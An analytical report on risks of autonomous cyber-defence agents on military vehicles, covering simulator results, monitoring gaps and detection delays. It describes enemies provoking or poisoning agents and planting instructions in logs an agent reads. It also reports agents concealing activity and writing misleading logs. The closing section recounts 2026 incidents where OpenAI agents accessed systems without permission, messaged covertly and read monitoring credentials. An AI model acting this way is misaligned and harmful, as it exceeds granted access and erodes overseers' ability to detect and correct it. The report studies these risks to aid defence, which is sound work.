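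Agents also arouse suspicion by trying to stay hidden. In De Lucia and colleagues' design, they split their messages into small pieces, disguise them as ordinary traffic and send them by different routes, much as malware does. An agent that notices such traffic and cannot authenticate the sender has good reason to treat a friendly agent as hostile.

Agents can struggle to agree even when all of them are healthy. In one of Kott and colleagues' examples, Agent A finds that a service is behaving maliciously and warns Agent B, which runs the same service. Agent B may stop the service at once, finish its current task first, negotiate who does what, or ignore the warning. Suppose the service relays position reports, and each agent is willing to stop its own copy as long as the other stays up. If B's answer is lost, A does not know which choice B made. An acknowledgement would help only if it arrived,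 and B could not be sure that it had. No fixed number of messages over an unreliable link can make both agents certain. If both stop the service, the unit loses its position reports.

Other friendly defences can also interfere with an agent. Théron and Kott warn that a host system's security features will stop or destroy agents that are incompatible with them. Antivirus software that removed an agent halfway through a repair could leave a steering computer isolated, with nothing on board to reconnect it. Kott also wants a clear procedure for handing control between the agent and a remote centre. Without one, staff who regain contact might restart a service that the agent then shuts down again.

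### An enemy who provokes the agent

An enemy who understands the agent can use it to attack the network it protects. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* points out that attackers may not need to cause damage themselves if they can induce defensive agents to cause it for them. For example, an attacker would have to gain control of an air-defence radar to switch it off directly, but he may only need to make it look infected for the agent to switch it off. The agent already has administrator privileges, so the attacker doesn't need to steal its credentials.

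The enemy can also time a provoked false positive so that the agent disables the radar five minutes before the aircraft arrive, whereas an accidental one may happen on a night with no raid. The enemy might provoke small reactions beforehand to learn how the agent behaves. Restricting the agent to milder actions would reduce what the enemy could gain, though a series of them might still slow the radar enough to help the raid.

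Corrupting the agent's data takes longer and may be harder to trace. Ligo, Kott and Linkov expect agents to learn from large amounts of data about known attacks and to recognise new attacks with similar characteristics. An enemy who could alter that data might teach the agent to treat a friendly system's normal behaviour as a sign of intrusion. The agent could then work well for months before isolating the friendly system the first time it behaved that way. If the behaviour occurs only when the system fires, a test without live firing would not trigger it. An agent that keeps learning in the field gives the enemy more opportunities, because some of its new data comes from networks the enemy has already broken into.

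An intruder may also plant instructions in text that a language-model agent reads, such as log entries and file names. If the agent mistakes them for instructions it should follow, it could carry them out with the defender's permissions.

### How small risks add up

Any single action may be quite safe, but an agent on a long mission takes many of them. Suppose, again as an illustration, that it takes 20 disruptive actions a day and that each has a 0.5% chance of disabling a service somebody needs. The chance that all 20 go well is 0.995²⁰, or about 90%, which leaves a 10% chance of at least one failure in a day. Over *d* days the chance of at least one failure is

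1 − 0.995²⁰ᵈ

| Time without correction | Disruptive actions | Chance of at least one failure | Average number of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 20 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 7 days | 140 | 50% | 0.7 |
| 30 days | 600 | 95% | 3 |

An agent that is right 99.5% of the time is therefore almost certain to disable something important within a month, yet a one-day trial would have a 90% chance of revealing no failure. To bring the monthly risk down to 5%, its designers would have to cut the chance of failure per action from one in 200 to about one in 11,700, or limit the agent to ten disruptive actions a month. The vehicle may still be better off with the agent, because malware would disable services too.

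The calculation assumes that the actions are independent and that each carries the same risk. Several of the failures described above break this assumption. Suppose that the agent is flawless on 199 vehicles out of 200, but the last has unusual wiring and every disruptive action there disables something. The average risk per action is still 0.5%, but the chance that a vehicle picked at random has a failure within 30 days is now 0.5% instead of 95%. The vehicle with unusual wiring has 20 failures a day. The average number of failures across all the vehicles is the same in both cases, so a commander could not tell from that average alone which situation he was in.

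One failure can also cause another. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, warns of "false feedback loops" in autonomous defences that work without human oversight. If an agent isolates a healthy navigation computer, the other computers on the vehicle will keep trying to reach it. These attempts resemble malware scanning for targets, so the agent isolates those computers too, and a 0.5% mistake leads to the loss of the whole vehicle.

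The risk per action also rises in combat, when the network is least like the one in training, and can approach 100% when an enemy has worked out how to provoke the agent. It may fall if the agent can recognise its first mistake and learn from it. In a large force, shared software is the most serious reason that failures are not independent. If 200 vehicles each average 0.1 failures a day, the force will have about 20 a day, spread across different places and hours, and can probably work around them. But if the same faulty update reaches every agent, all 200 vehicles may lose their radios within the same hour.

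## What simulations, exercises and past failures show

In 2024, a faulty update to defensive software disabled millions of computers in little more than an hour. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells a program called Falcon that watches computers for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, the company sent Falcon's Windows users a small file of new detection rules. According to CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis, the file required 21 inputs, but Falcon supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the twenty-first, it read past the end of its inputs in memory and crashed. Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so Windows crashed too. Earlier rules of this kind had accepted any value for the twenty-first input, so CrowdStrike's tests never exposed the mismatch, and a bug in its automatic checker let the file through.

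CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed, an average of about 109,000 a minute. The withdrawal protected only the machines that had not yet loaded the file. Many of the others crashed again at every restart, so technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. Six days later, CrowdStrike's chief executive said that 97% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online.

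A malfunctioning agent could cause a disaster similar to the one caused by CrowdStrike's Falcon software. Like Falcon, it has deep privileges on the system it protects, and every vehicle in a force may run the same copy. The repair could also need a person at the machine, and an uncrewed vehicle has nobody on board. But an agent's wrong decision would be harder to find in testing than Falcon's fault. The Falcon file crashed Windows whatever the computer was doing, so CrowdStrike could have found the fault by loading the file on one test machine. When an agent wrongly switches off a radio, it carries out a valid command correctly. Whether that does harm depends on the mission, so testing the command on one machine would not reveal the problem.

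The outage is therefore good evidence of how far a shared fault can spread, but not of how often an agent would choose the wrong action. Most public evidence on that comes from simulators.

### How CAGE Challenge 4 works

The CAGE Challenges come from The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), through which Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States share defence research. *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, 2025) presents the fourth challenge. The team that wrote it includes staff of the US Army, Navy and Air Force laboratories and the National Security Agency.

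In TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, released in February 2024, the agents defend a base that coordinates drone patrols. The base has a headquarters with three zones and two deployed networks, each with a restricted and an operational zone. The attacker starts in a contractor's network, which controls the drones and has no defender, and the agents can never remove it completely. It gains further footholds when a simulated user opens a phishing email or connects to a compromised service. Each zone has 1 to 6 servers and 3 to 10 user computers, and the numbers are redrawn for every run.

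Four of the five agents defend one zone each, and the fifth defends all of headquarters. Each agent sees alerts only from its own segment. Some can exchange eight-bit messages, enough for 256 different signals. About 1% of ordinary users' actions also set off false alerts.

Investigating a computer or setting up a decoy takes the agent two time steps, removing malicious programs takes three, and restoring a computer to a known good state takes five. Blocking traffic between zones takes one step, but the block stays until the agent lifts it.

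The score starts at zero and can only fall. The simulator deducts points when a user cannot work, when a user connects to a compromised service, and when the attacker disrupts a machine. A run lasts 500 steps and has three phases. In the first, all zones have the same low priority. In the second, one deployed network carries out its mission, and in the third, the other does. During each mission, the simulator deducts more points for failures in the network carrying it out.

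| Event | First phase | While network A's mission is active |
|---|---|---|
| User's local work fails, operational zone A | −1 | −10 |
| Attacker disrupts a machine, operational zone A | −1 | −10 |
| User's local work fails, restricted zone A | −1 | −2 |
| Attacker disrupts a machine, restricted zone A | −1 | −3 |
| User's local work fails, headquarters | −1 | −1 |
| Attacker disrupts a machine, headquarters | −3 | −3 |

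An agent therefore loses one point for restoring a machine, and more if the user tries to work during the five steps when the computer is unavailable. If the user tries in two of those steps, a restoration in operational zone A loses the agent 3 points in total in the first phase and 21 during the mission. This design is sensible because it makes the penalty for the same defensive step larger when people depend on the machine. The agent can also lose points for blocking traffic. In the first phase, a failed connection in the contractor's network, where the attacker is based, loses it 5 points, so it cannot cut that network off without penalty.

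### What a good score hides

The challenge ranks each entry by its average score over 100 runs, which does not show whether the agent or the attacker caused the losses. During the mission, an agent loses 100 points if it stops ten users from working in operational zone A, and the same number if it lets the attacker disrupt ten machines there. A commander would want to know the difference, because an agent that stops users from working could be a danger even when no enemy is present.

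The penalty for restoration is also an unreliable measure of how many restorations took place. According to TTCP's description, an agent must wait for one action to finish before it starts another. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026), an audit of the challenge, found that the simulator does not enforce this. If an agent requests a restoration while it is busy, the simulator ignores the request but still deducts the point, and the standard observations do not show that the action never ran. Five agents that requested a restoration at every step would lose 2,500 points but could complete only 500 restorations between them. A low score may therefore reflect needless requests as well as needless restorations.

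Some losses occur even without an attack. The third challenge, the closest of the series to a battlefield, simulated a network of drones that relay messages for one another. *Canaries and Whistles* (2023) reports an average score of −8,292 with no defence. With the malware switched off, the score was still −355, because users sometimes tried to reach drones they had no route to. Without the second figure, a reader might blame even an excellent defender for losses it could not prevent.

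An average score can also hide a rare but serious failure. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the winner of an early round, which scored −8.09 over 100 steps against the harder of two active attackers. The defender lost 10 points for each step the operational server was compromised, so the paper concludes that, on average, the server was never compromised. The server could still have been compromised in some runs, because an attacker holding it for 20 steps in one run out of 50 would lower the average by only 4 points.

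The results of Challenge 4 also weaken the case for learning agents. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) reports that the entry it describes came fifth overall and was the best of those that did not rely on hand-written rules. Agents that follow written rules defended better in this contest, and they are also easier to inspect.

### Rewards and restorations

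Designers often assume that an agent will use an action sparingly if they attach a penalty to it. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, tested this with MiniCAGE, a corrected and faster version of the second CAGE Challenge. They trained some agents on the standard reward, which deducts 1 point for each restoration, 1 for each step that an office server is compromised, 0.1 for a compromised user computer and 10 for a successful attack on the operational server. They trained others on a "sparse" reward, which has no penalty for restoring and gives one point for each step in which no computer is compromised and the attacker is still among the user computers. For each reward, they trained 25 agents and tested them over 1,000 runs of 100 steps.

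| Average per run | Standard reward | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
| Restorations, all machines | 86 | 66 |
| Restorations of user computers | 16 | 63 |
| Restorations of office servers | 57 | 3 |
| Restorations of the operational server | 12 | 0.4 |
| Takeovers of office servers | 22 | 1.3 |
| Successful attacks on the operational server | 0.03 | 0.28 |

Agents trained without a penalty for restoring computers made fewer restorations. They restored mostly user computers, which stopped the attacker early and spared the servers that many people share. The standard reward penalised a restoration as heavily as leaving a user computer infected for ten steps, so agents trained on it tended to leave the attacker on user computers and fight it on the servers. They lost about 99 points a run under the standard CAGE scoring, 86 of them for their own restorations.

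However, with the sparse reward, attacks on the operational server succeeded about nine times as often, in roughly one run in four instead of one in 33. In the worst 5% of cases, the sparse agents also had more compromised machines than the standard ones. If the server were a ship's steering computer, a captain might well prefer the agent that restored more often.

Both kinds of agent restored far too often for a vehicle in combat. This may be partly because Bates and colleagues did not tune the training settings. The early CAGE winner lost only about 8 points in 100 steps, so if each restore carried a one-point penalty in that round too, it restored at most about eight times on average.

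Results from a second simulator, Yawning Titan, show that a count of compromised machines can be misleading. The attacker compromises a machine in 90% of steps, so when it moves first, even a perfect defender averages 0.9 compromised machines per step. On networks of up to 50 machines, agents trained with sparse rewards matched that average by restoring a machine at all 100 steps. The count does not include the work that users lost. Agents with an explicit penalty restored 81 times in the same setting, so the finding that sparse rewards lead to fewer restorations holds in MiniCAGE but not here.

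The order of moves also matters. When the defender moved first, the same kind of agent placed decoys at almost every step and rarely restored machines. When the order varied, the average number of compromised machines rose from 0.9 to 6.9 for these agents, and from 5.7 to 13.2 for agents with the most elaborate penalties. Real attackers do not take turns, so scores from a fixed order are probably too good.

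### Networks the agent has not seen

Most learned agents work on only one network. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* presents TERLA, a method for overcoming this limit. TERLA represents the network as a graph of connected machines and compresses the graph into a summary of fixed size. The agent then chooses from five general actions, such as "re-image the most compromised host", and ordinary software identifies which machine that is. The same agent can therefore defend a zone with five computers or a headquarters with forty.

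The study tested it in Challenge 4, over 100 runs. Effectiveness here is the share of the undefended network's losses that the agents avoided.

| Defence | Average score | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| None | −6,650 | 0% |
| Random actions | −5,150 | 23% |
| Standard learned agents | −2,825 | 58% |
| Separate TERLA agent for each segment | −2,773 | 58% |
| One TERLA agent, copied to every segment | −2,048 | 69% |

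The copied agent did best, probably because it gathered experience from every segment during training. This is encouraging for a force whose vehicles all differ slightly. But the segments came from the same simulator, with the same kinds of attacker, alerts and users, and the unfamiliar networks differed only in their number of computers. The test did not cover an ally's equipment, a damaged cable or a radio that crews had moved between vehicles.

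TERLA agents acted in only 6% to 7% of steps, against about a third for the standard agents. These figures may understate how disruptive TERLA agents are, because their most frequent action was restoring, and each restoration lasts five steps. If the figures count the actions that an agent starts, a TERLA agent could be in the middle of a restoration for up to a third of the time. The simulator's scoring may also favour TERLA, because TERLA agents wait for each action to finish, while the standard agents can lose points for restorations that never run. This could explain part of the 777-point gap between the standard agents and the copied one.

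The training reward is a further concern because it covered the attacker's presence and the health of services, but not whether users could reach them, and it did not penalise restoring. The copied agent restored more often in the second and third phases, when lost work in the active zone counts ten times as much. The study recommends that TERLA should advise people on an emulated network as a step towards full autonomy.

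### What simulators leave out

In November 2025, 25 specialists from universities, companies and governments held a workshop on the weaknesses of these simulators. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) divides the gap between simulation and reality into two parts. One is the difference between the simulated network and a real one, and the other arises when designers reduce the task to observations, actions, time steps and rewards.

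For anyone worried about disruption, the lack of realistic simulated users is among the most important omissions. Without them, an agent can learn to defend well while cutting off normal traffic, without losing points for it. Simulated attackers are often too simple. They usually follow a fixed strategy, so an agent may learn to beat that strategy and fail against an enemy who adapts. Some simulators also give the agent what the workshop called "magic" observations, such as a list of the computers that are truly infected, which no vehicle has.

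Simulators also differ from real networks in how they handle time. On a real network, attackers, users and defenders act at once, and an action may take seconds or minutes. Most simulators also end a run after a fixed number of steps and restart with a clean network. If each step in Challenge 4 stood for one minute, a run would cover a little over eight hours. Training this way doesn't expose an agent to the effects of a mistake it made a week earlier, or to an intruder who waits for months.

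Hicks and colleagues recommend that researchers measure what happens to the network, including which machines the agent acts on and how often, instead of relying on average reward. They also recommend training each method several times independently, because two agents with the same design can behave differently.

British researchers have moved some way towards using real equipment. *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* (Miles, Farmer and colleagues, 2024) summarises a programme for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research arm. One project simulated a convoy in which driverless supply vehicles follow a crewed one. The agents earned 5 points for each vehicle that arrived on time with its cargo, 4 if it arrived late with its cargo, 2 if it arrived without its cargo, and none if it never arrived. This reward properly accounts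 for needless disruption, because an agent earns nothing for a vehicle it strands itself. The agents outperformed others that acted at random, which is a low standard.

Another project simulated a ship's propulsion and chilled-water systems. Teams of agents could contain an infection, remove it or restore a machine, and they won more than 95% of the time even when they saw only 75% of the alerts. This result does not show how the agents would cope with false alerts. In a simpler test, a learned agent beat rules written by a human expert in about half of the cases, but it did adapt to an accidental misconfiguration that the rules had missed.

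The most realistic trial in the programme used physical equipment, including sensors, a small robot, servers and laptops. An agent called VIRA faced a real cyberattack, and Miles and colleagues judged its actions comparable to those of a human defender. VIRA can trigger containment itself or recommend it to an operator who has no cyber training. The trial is useful evidence that an agent trained in simulation can work on real machines, but it doesn't show how containment would affect a crew that needed the robot for other work. Hicks and colleagues report that another part of the programme also had some success in moving an agent from a simulator to a real system, after a lot of engineering.

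### Language models and commercial defences

Less is publicly known about the harm that language-model defenders do to legitimate services. Castro and colleagues tested theirs in Challenge 4, which penalises the defender when users lose work. But the score combines needless shutdowns with successful attacks, so a language model's total, like any other agent's, doesn't show how much each contributed.

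In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) used a real security product instead. They built a laboratory network of eight computers protected by Microsoft Defender and had two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B, choose Defender's settings. After each change, an automated attacker tried to break in, and the language model received the results before choosing again. This measures how well the settings stop an attacker, but researchers would need a separate test, with people or programs doing ordinary work, to find out what the settings had broken.

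Microsoft Defender has its own automation, which acts without approval by default. In Prinos and Brush's early trials, alerts left over from previous runs made it treat the computers as high-risk. It isolated machines and restricted user accounts, and several runs in a row produced almost no data. The researchers had to add a cleaning stage between runs. Their software could release the isolated machines, but a person had to release the accounts.

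In this case the automation's suspicion of an attack was correct. The example still shows that old alerts can make defensive software more aggressive later, and that some of its actions cannot be undone automatically. An agent on a vehicle may have to run on the same computer as such a product, and investigators would then struggle to tell which of the two had shut something down. Prinos and Brush similarly argue that experimenters cannot credit or blame an agent unless they separate its actions from the product's.

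They also cite a four-year study of real security centres, where analysts received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day and only 0.01% were linked to real attacks. In the earlier illustration of an agent's false alarms, about 1% of alerts were real. Alerts on a vehicle may be quite different, but an agent that used ordinary office detectors would have a much harder task than that illustration suggests.

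### The NATO exercise

AICA itself has been used with military defenders in one well-documented case. Its international working group built a first prototype in 2021. In *Case Study A*, Blakely, Horsthemke and colleagues (2023) describe a self-contained demonstration that could respond to an indicated attack with a defensive action in a narrow range of scenarios. It did not yet include the components for reasoning, and it ran as several separate software packages at once, which they thought could overload the computer on a drone or weapon.

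A prototype from Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, then took part in NATO's Cyber Coalition exercise in Estonia in November 2022. Six teams had to set up the computer systems and power supply of an imaginary military base and keep them running. They worked remotely from different countries, did not know the scenario beforehand, and attacked one another throughout. Each team had a simulated microgrid, a small local power network. SoS-VO's *International Experts Put Argonne's Cybersecurity Defense Software Through the Wringer* notes that a power cut of more than ten minutes could take critical systems offline.

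The organisers gave the prototype to three of the teams, chosen at random. It collected and analysed data and advised its users, according to Potomac Officers Club's *ANL Computer Defense Software Prototype Tested at NATO's Cyber Defense Exercise*. It may also have been able to take some actions itself, since Blakely, Billings and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise*, list automated responses among the things to improve. But people ran each team's defence, so this was a test of human teams assisted by software.

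The evaluation relied on the teams' own reports and the total time their systems stayed up. Uptime is a good measure because it falls whether an enemy or a defender switches something off. The abstract gives no uptime figures, but even with them, six teams would have been too few to show whether AICA helped. If AICA made no difference, the three teams that had it would still have had a one in twenty chance of taking the top three places. The teams' results also depended on one another, since an attacker who found one team hard to break into could switch to another.

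The exercise showed that outside teams could use the prototype under pressure. It did not test the situation IST-152 designed AICA for, in which no human is present to accept or reject the advice.

### What nobody has measured

No public trial has left an agent to defend a real military vehicle, ship or drone for weeks without supervision. Army Cyber Command's agents work on a live network, but people check them. The physical trials in Dstl's programme used testbeds, and the CAGE agents have defended only virtual systems.

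There is no public figure for how many needless disruptive actions an agent takes in a month of real operation, or how long the affected functions stay unavailable. Researchers could collect some of this data in peacetime by running an agent on a vehicle during ordinary exercises with no attacker, so that every disruptive action it took would be a false alarm. A long trial would also include the repairs, software updates and borrowed radios that simulators omit.

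Nobody has publicly compared an agent on such a platform with the simpler alternatives either. A commander deciding whether to install one would want to know how often the vehicle completed its mission with the agent, with a short list of pre-approved responses, and with no automatic defence. The convoy project's reward would suit that comparison because it counts the vehicles and cargo that arrive. The hardest case to test is an enemy who has studied the agent and tries to provoke it while the vehicle's communications are jammed. A trial would need a skilled human team to play that enemy, and enough runs to tell whether good results were due to the agent or to luck.

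## Why a malfunction may be slow to detect

An agent can do well in every trial and still malfunction in the field. People then have to discover both that a vehicle has lost a function and that the agent caused the loss. A crew may notice within seconds that its radio is dead but blame the enemy for weeks. The CrowdStrike outage was easier to trace because millions of connected computers crashed together soon after one update. Investigators have much less evidence when an isolated vehicle's agent makes smaller mistakes.

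### Late reports

A remote centre judges whether a machine is healthy from telemetry, the routine readings the machine sends back. When the link is down, the centre receives none. De Lucia and colleagues therefore want agents to store compressed records on their own devices and upload them once they return to a less contested area. If an agent makes a mistake on the first day of a ten-day patrol under radio silence, headquarters may not receive the record until the patrol ends.

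When a vehicle is under radio silence, a lack of reports also no longer signals a fault. In an office, a computer that normally reports every minute attracts attention when it stops. But headquarters expects a vehicle under radio silence to be quiet, so it cannot tell a healthy agent from one that has shut down the radio by mistake.

### An agent that hides

Kott and colleagues require the agent to reside on its platform "in a persistent and stealthy manner". It uses camouflage and deception to hide itself and its actions from malware. They do not want to hide it from its own side, but most concealment methods work against anyone who lacks the right access, including a friendly mechanic.

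De Lucia and colleagues' agent runs outside the device's operating system, so neither malware nor a mechanic's diagnostic program running inside that system could detect it. The command node also keeps changing its address according to a rule the agents share, and the agents disguise their messages, so a technician who recorded all the traffic on a vehicle's bus would struggle to pick out the messages they had exchanged.

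The architecture's chapter on execution also describes a tool that lets the agent place itself between a legitimate service and the network, relay the service's traffic, and move it to an unusual port without changing anything on the host computer. If such a move cut off a gun's targeting data, a technician who inspected the targeting computer would find nothing wrong with its settings.

Designers could give the crew an authorised view of the agent's activity, but malware might also find it. Kott and colleagues list the relationship between stealth and security among their open research questions, so the architecture leaves open how visible an agent can safely be to its own side.

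### A gap between monitors

AICA's designers leave a vehicle's physical behaviour to other monitors, which is reasonable because a program built to deal with malware is poorly suited to assessing steering. However, neither the agent nor these monitors may have enough information to identify a malfunction. If the agent restarts the navigation computer and the vehicle then drifts off the road, the restart appears only in the agent's records and the drift only in the steering monitor's. Somebody has to match the two sets of records by time to connect the events, and on an uncrewed vehicle this may have to wait until it returns.

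The agent checks the effects of its own actions mainly where it predicts they will occur. In Kott and colleagues' design, it monitors the data, access rights and integrity of the components that an action should affect. After restarting the navigation computer, it would examine that computer closely. It would examine a gun that relies on the computer only if it had information about the connection, and with that information it might not have chosen the restart. The agent is therefore likely to miss harm that it failed to predict. Its general sensing function covers the whole system in less detail and might catch some of these cases.

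### The agent as the main witness

Soldiers in a fight cannot read every alert. De Lucia and colleagues want the agent to select the few that soldiers need, since irrelevant information could harm the mission. A faulty agent would select alerts with the same poor judgement that caused the fault. If it blocks requests for artillery fire because it mistakes them for a cyberattack, it may leave them off the screen as routine or display them as an attack that it has defeated.

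The agent's log can mislead in the same way. De Lucia and colleagues want the agent to record the attacks it detects and whether each response succeeded. If the agent mistakes a friendly message for an attack and blocks it, the log will show a detected attack and, because the message stopped, a successful response. Once the logs are uploaded, developers would use them to improve other agents, so a mistake that nobody recognised could spread through training to agents across the whole force.

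On an isolated vehicle, the agent may also hold the only useful log. It has administrator access to the computer's own logs, so a fault could damage those as well. De Lucia and colleagues suggest splitting stored information into fragments and spreading them over many devices, so that an enemy who captures one device learns little. Unless the fragments have backup copies, losing a few devices in battle could leave investigators with an incomplete record.

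Checking whether an agent's software has been altered would not reveal bad judgement. The appendix on security in Kott and colleagues' report proposes a trusted chip that records a fingerprint of the software only when the computer starts. Malware that altered the agent an hour later would therefore go undetected until the next restart. The appendix calls for new techniques to check the agent while it runs. If these only compared the agent's program with an approved copy, they would still not detect poor training in an agent whose software was intact.

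The architecture has a place for "self-assurance", which suggests that the agent should assess its own reliability. In 2019, the group still listed the definition and theory of self-assurance as research problems, along with methods for raising an alert when an agent departs from its goals.

### More likely explanations

A crew whose radio goes dead has good reason to suspect something other than the agent. If, for example, jamming caused 70 out of 100 such failures, damage or wear 20, enemy malware 8 and the agent 2, a crew that sensibly checked the most likely causes first would check the agent last.

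A malfunction may go undetected because ordinary repairs can remove both the symptom and the evidence. Suppose a crew loses its radio link, then restarts the radio or borrows another one, and the link comes back. If the restart also cleared a block that the agent had imposed, the crew will probably conclude that the radio was faulty. Any jamming may also stop at about the same time, which would seem to explain the lost link.

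A malfunction is even harder to diagnose when real malware is present. If the agent needlessly shuts down an infected computer, investigators who find the malware have little reason to look for a second cause. They could switch the agent off to see whether the failures stop, but that would leave the vehicle undefended. If the failures came only once every few days, the crew would have to wait a long time for an answer.

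### Too many agents to watch

Even when the communications link works, a supervisor may not have time to review what the agents do. If one supervisor is responsible for 50 vehicles, each with one agent that takes 20 disruptive actions a day, the supervisor has 1,000 actions to review daily. In an eight-hour shift, the supervisor would have about 29 seconds for each.

The supervisor could instead examine one action in 20 properly. If 0.5% of actions are harmful, as in the earlier illustration, five harmful actions occur each day and the supervisor finds one about every four days. Nearly all the other actions the supervisor examines are correct, which gives the supervisor good reason to trust the agents. People also tend to check reliable automation less carefully over time, so the supervisor may overlook a harmful action even when it is on the screen.

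The experts Lohn and colleagues interviewed wanted agents to log their decisions and reasons, and to give operators enough data to understand events accurately. Lohn and colleagues acknowledge that agents may act faster than people can review their actions. A complete log would let investigators reconstruct a mistake once somebody had noticed it, but would not alert anyone to it.

### Why small harm hides longest

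A vehicle might lose some function twice a day on average for ordinary reasons, such as jamming or a loose cable. Suppose a malfunctioning agent raises the average to three. Even without the malfunction, about 32% of days would have three or more failures, so one such day is weak evidence of a malfunction. An observer has to gather evidence over many days.

A standard sequential test does this by keeping a running total. Let λ₀ be the old average number of failures a day and λ₁ the new one. If failures occur independently at a steady rate, the daily count follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution, and a day with *n* failures adds

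*n* × ln(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀)

to the total. This is the logarithm of how many times likelier that day's count is under the new rate than under the old one. With averages of 2 and 3, a day with five failures adds 1.03 and a day with three adds 0.22, while a day with two subtracts 0.19.

The observer raises the alarm when the total reaches a threshold, commonly ln 100, or about 4.6. At that threshold, the whole record is 100 times as likely if the rate has risen as if it has not changed. If the rate has not changed, the total has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching the threshold.

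Once the malfunction has begun, the average count is λ₁. The total therefore grows each day by an average of

λ₁ × ln(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀)

The observer gains this much information per day, and dividing the threshold by it gives the approximate time to an alarm. For a rise from 2 to 3, the daily gain is 3 × 0.405 − 1 = 0.216, so the alarm takes 4.6 / 0.216, or about 21 days. For a rise from 2 to 20, the daily gain is 20 × 2.303 − 18 = 28.05, so the alarm takes 4.6 / 28.05 days, or about 4 hours.

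| Failures a day (2 before the malfunction) | Information gained a day | Time to alarm | Extra failures by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.058 | 80 days | 40 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 21 days | 21 |
| 4 | 0.773 | 6 days | 12 |
| 20 | 28.05 | 4 hours | 3 |

A mild malfunction can do more total damage than a severe one before anyone catches it. At three failures a day, the crew suffers 21 extra failures before the alarm, compared with three extra failures at 20 a day. These rates are illustrative and were not measured on any vehicle.

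The test also assumes an observer who knows both rates, sees every failure and starts counting when the malfunction starts. If the crew reports only half of the failures, each day provides half as much information and detection takes 43 days instead of 21. If combat already causes ten failures a day, one extra failure a day takes about 95 days to detect. The test would also raise the alarm if the enemy began to jam more often, because it detects a change in the failure rate, not its cause.

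People at headquarters must also wait for the vehicle's next contact. If a vehicle uploads its records only after each ten-day patrol and the malfunction begins as it leaves, headquarters learns of the severe malfunction on day 10 instead of after four hours, and of the milder one on day 30 instead of day 21. A crew member or a program on board could avoid this wait by running the same test without a link.

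Isolation also prevents headquarters from combining evidence from many vehicles. Suppose 200 vehicles receive the same faulty update and failures on each rise from 2 to 3 a day. A crew with only its own vehicle's record still needs three weeks to detect the rise, while a centre in contact with all the vehicles can detect it in about two and a half hours because it receives 200 times as much information a day.

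A daily count won't reveal a fault in a function that people rarely use. If the agent disables an emergency beacon that the crew tests once a month, the crew won't discover the fault until the next test or emergency.

### Delays at AI companies in 2026

Two incidents in 2026 provide actual delays to compare with the calculation. Both involved OpenAI agents on connected systems, where security staff had far more monitoring tools and records than a vehicle's crew would have. In each case, the date the company detected the problem must be distinguished from the date it told the victim.

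In June, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese gave the date as 18 June, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, places the access between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

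OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, so detection took up to eight weeks. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. Those further four weeks were a delay in disclosure and don't show that the intrusion was hard to find.

Services Australia did not detect the intrusion itself. Its staff read the email on 11 September, 84 days after the intrusion, and confirmed the portal's weakness four days later. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach.

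The second incident is the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents compromised parts of that company's systems between 11 and 13 July, during internal tests of their hacking ability. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity on its own systems, but nobody yet connected it with Hugging Face. Investigators found evidence of the connection and informed Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the attack began and seven days after it ended. OpenAI publicly announced its agents' involvement on 21 July, so in this case disclosure came soon after detection.

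Hugging Face had discovered the attack and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Both companies then knew about the damage, but neither had traced it to OpenAI's agents. Similarly, a crew that has lost its radio and suspects the enemy knows about the damage but has not traced it to its own defence agent.

OpenAI had also seen earlier signs of trouble. On 26 May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages in an unintended way and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a test of the agents' hacking skills. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. The responders may have accepted the activity more readily because the test was supposed to involve hacking. A supervisor could similarly accept a defensive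 agent shutting down a system needlessly, because shutting systems down is part of its job.

The agents' activity then made an internal software service unavailable late on 4 July. After an alert on 5 July, responders found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of the service, and took it offline that day. The outage prompted a much stronger response than the less obvious signs had. That response still did not solve the problem, since the tests resumed on 7 July and the leaders responsible for incident response had not yet understood the significance of the agents' messages.

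An agent with wide access may also reach the tools that monitor it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including credentials for its monitoring tool. According to OpenAI's timeline, this happened a few hours after the alert of 19 July, so the access does not explain why the company had taken so long to notice.

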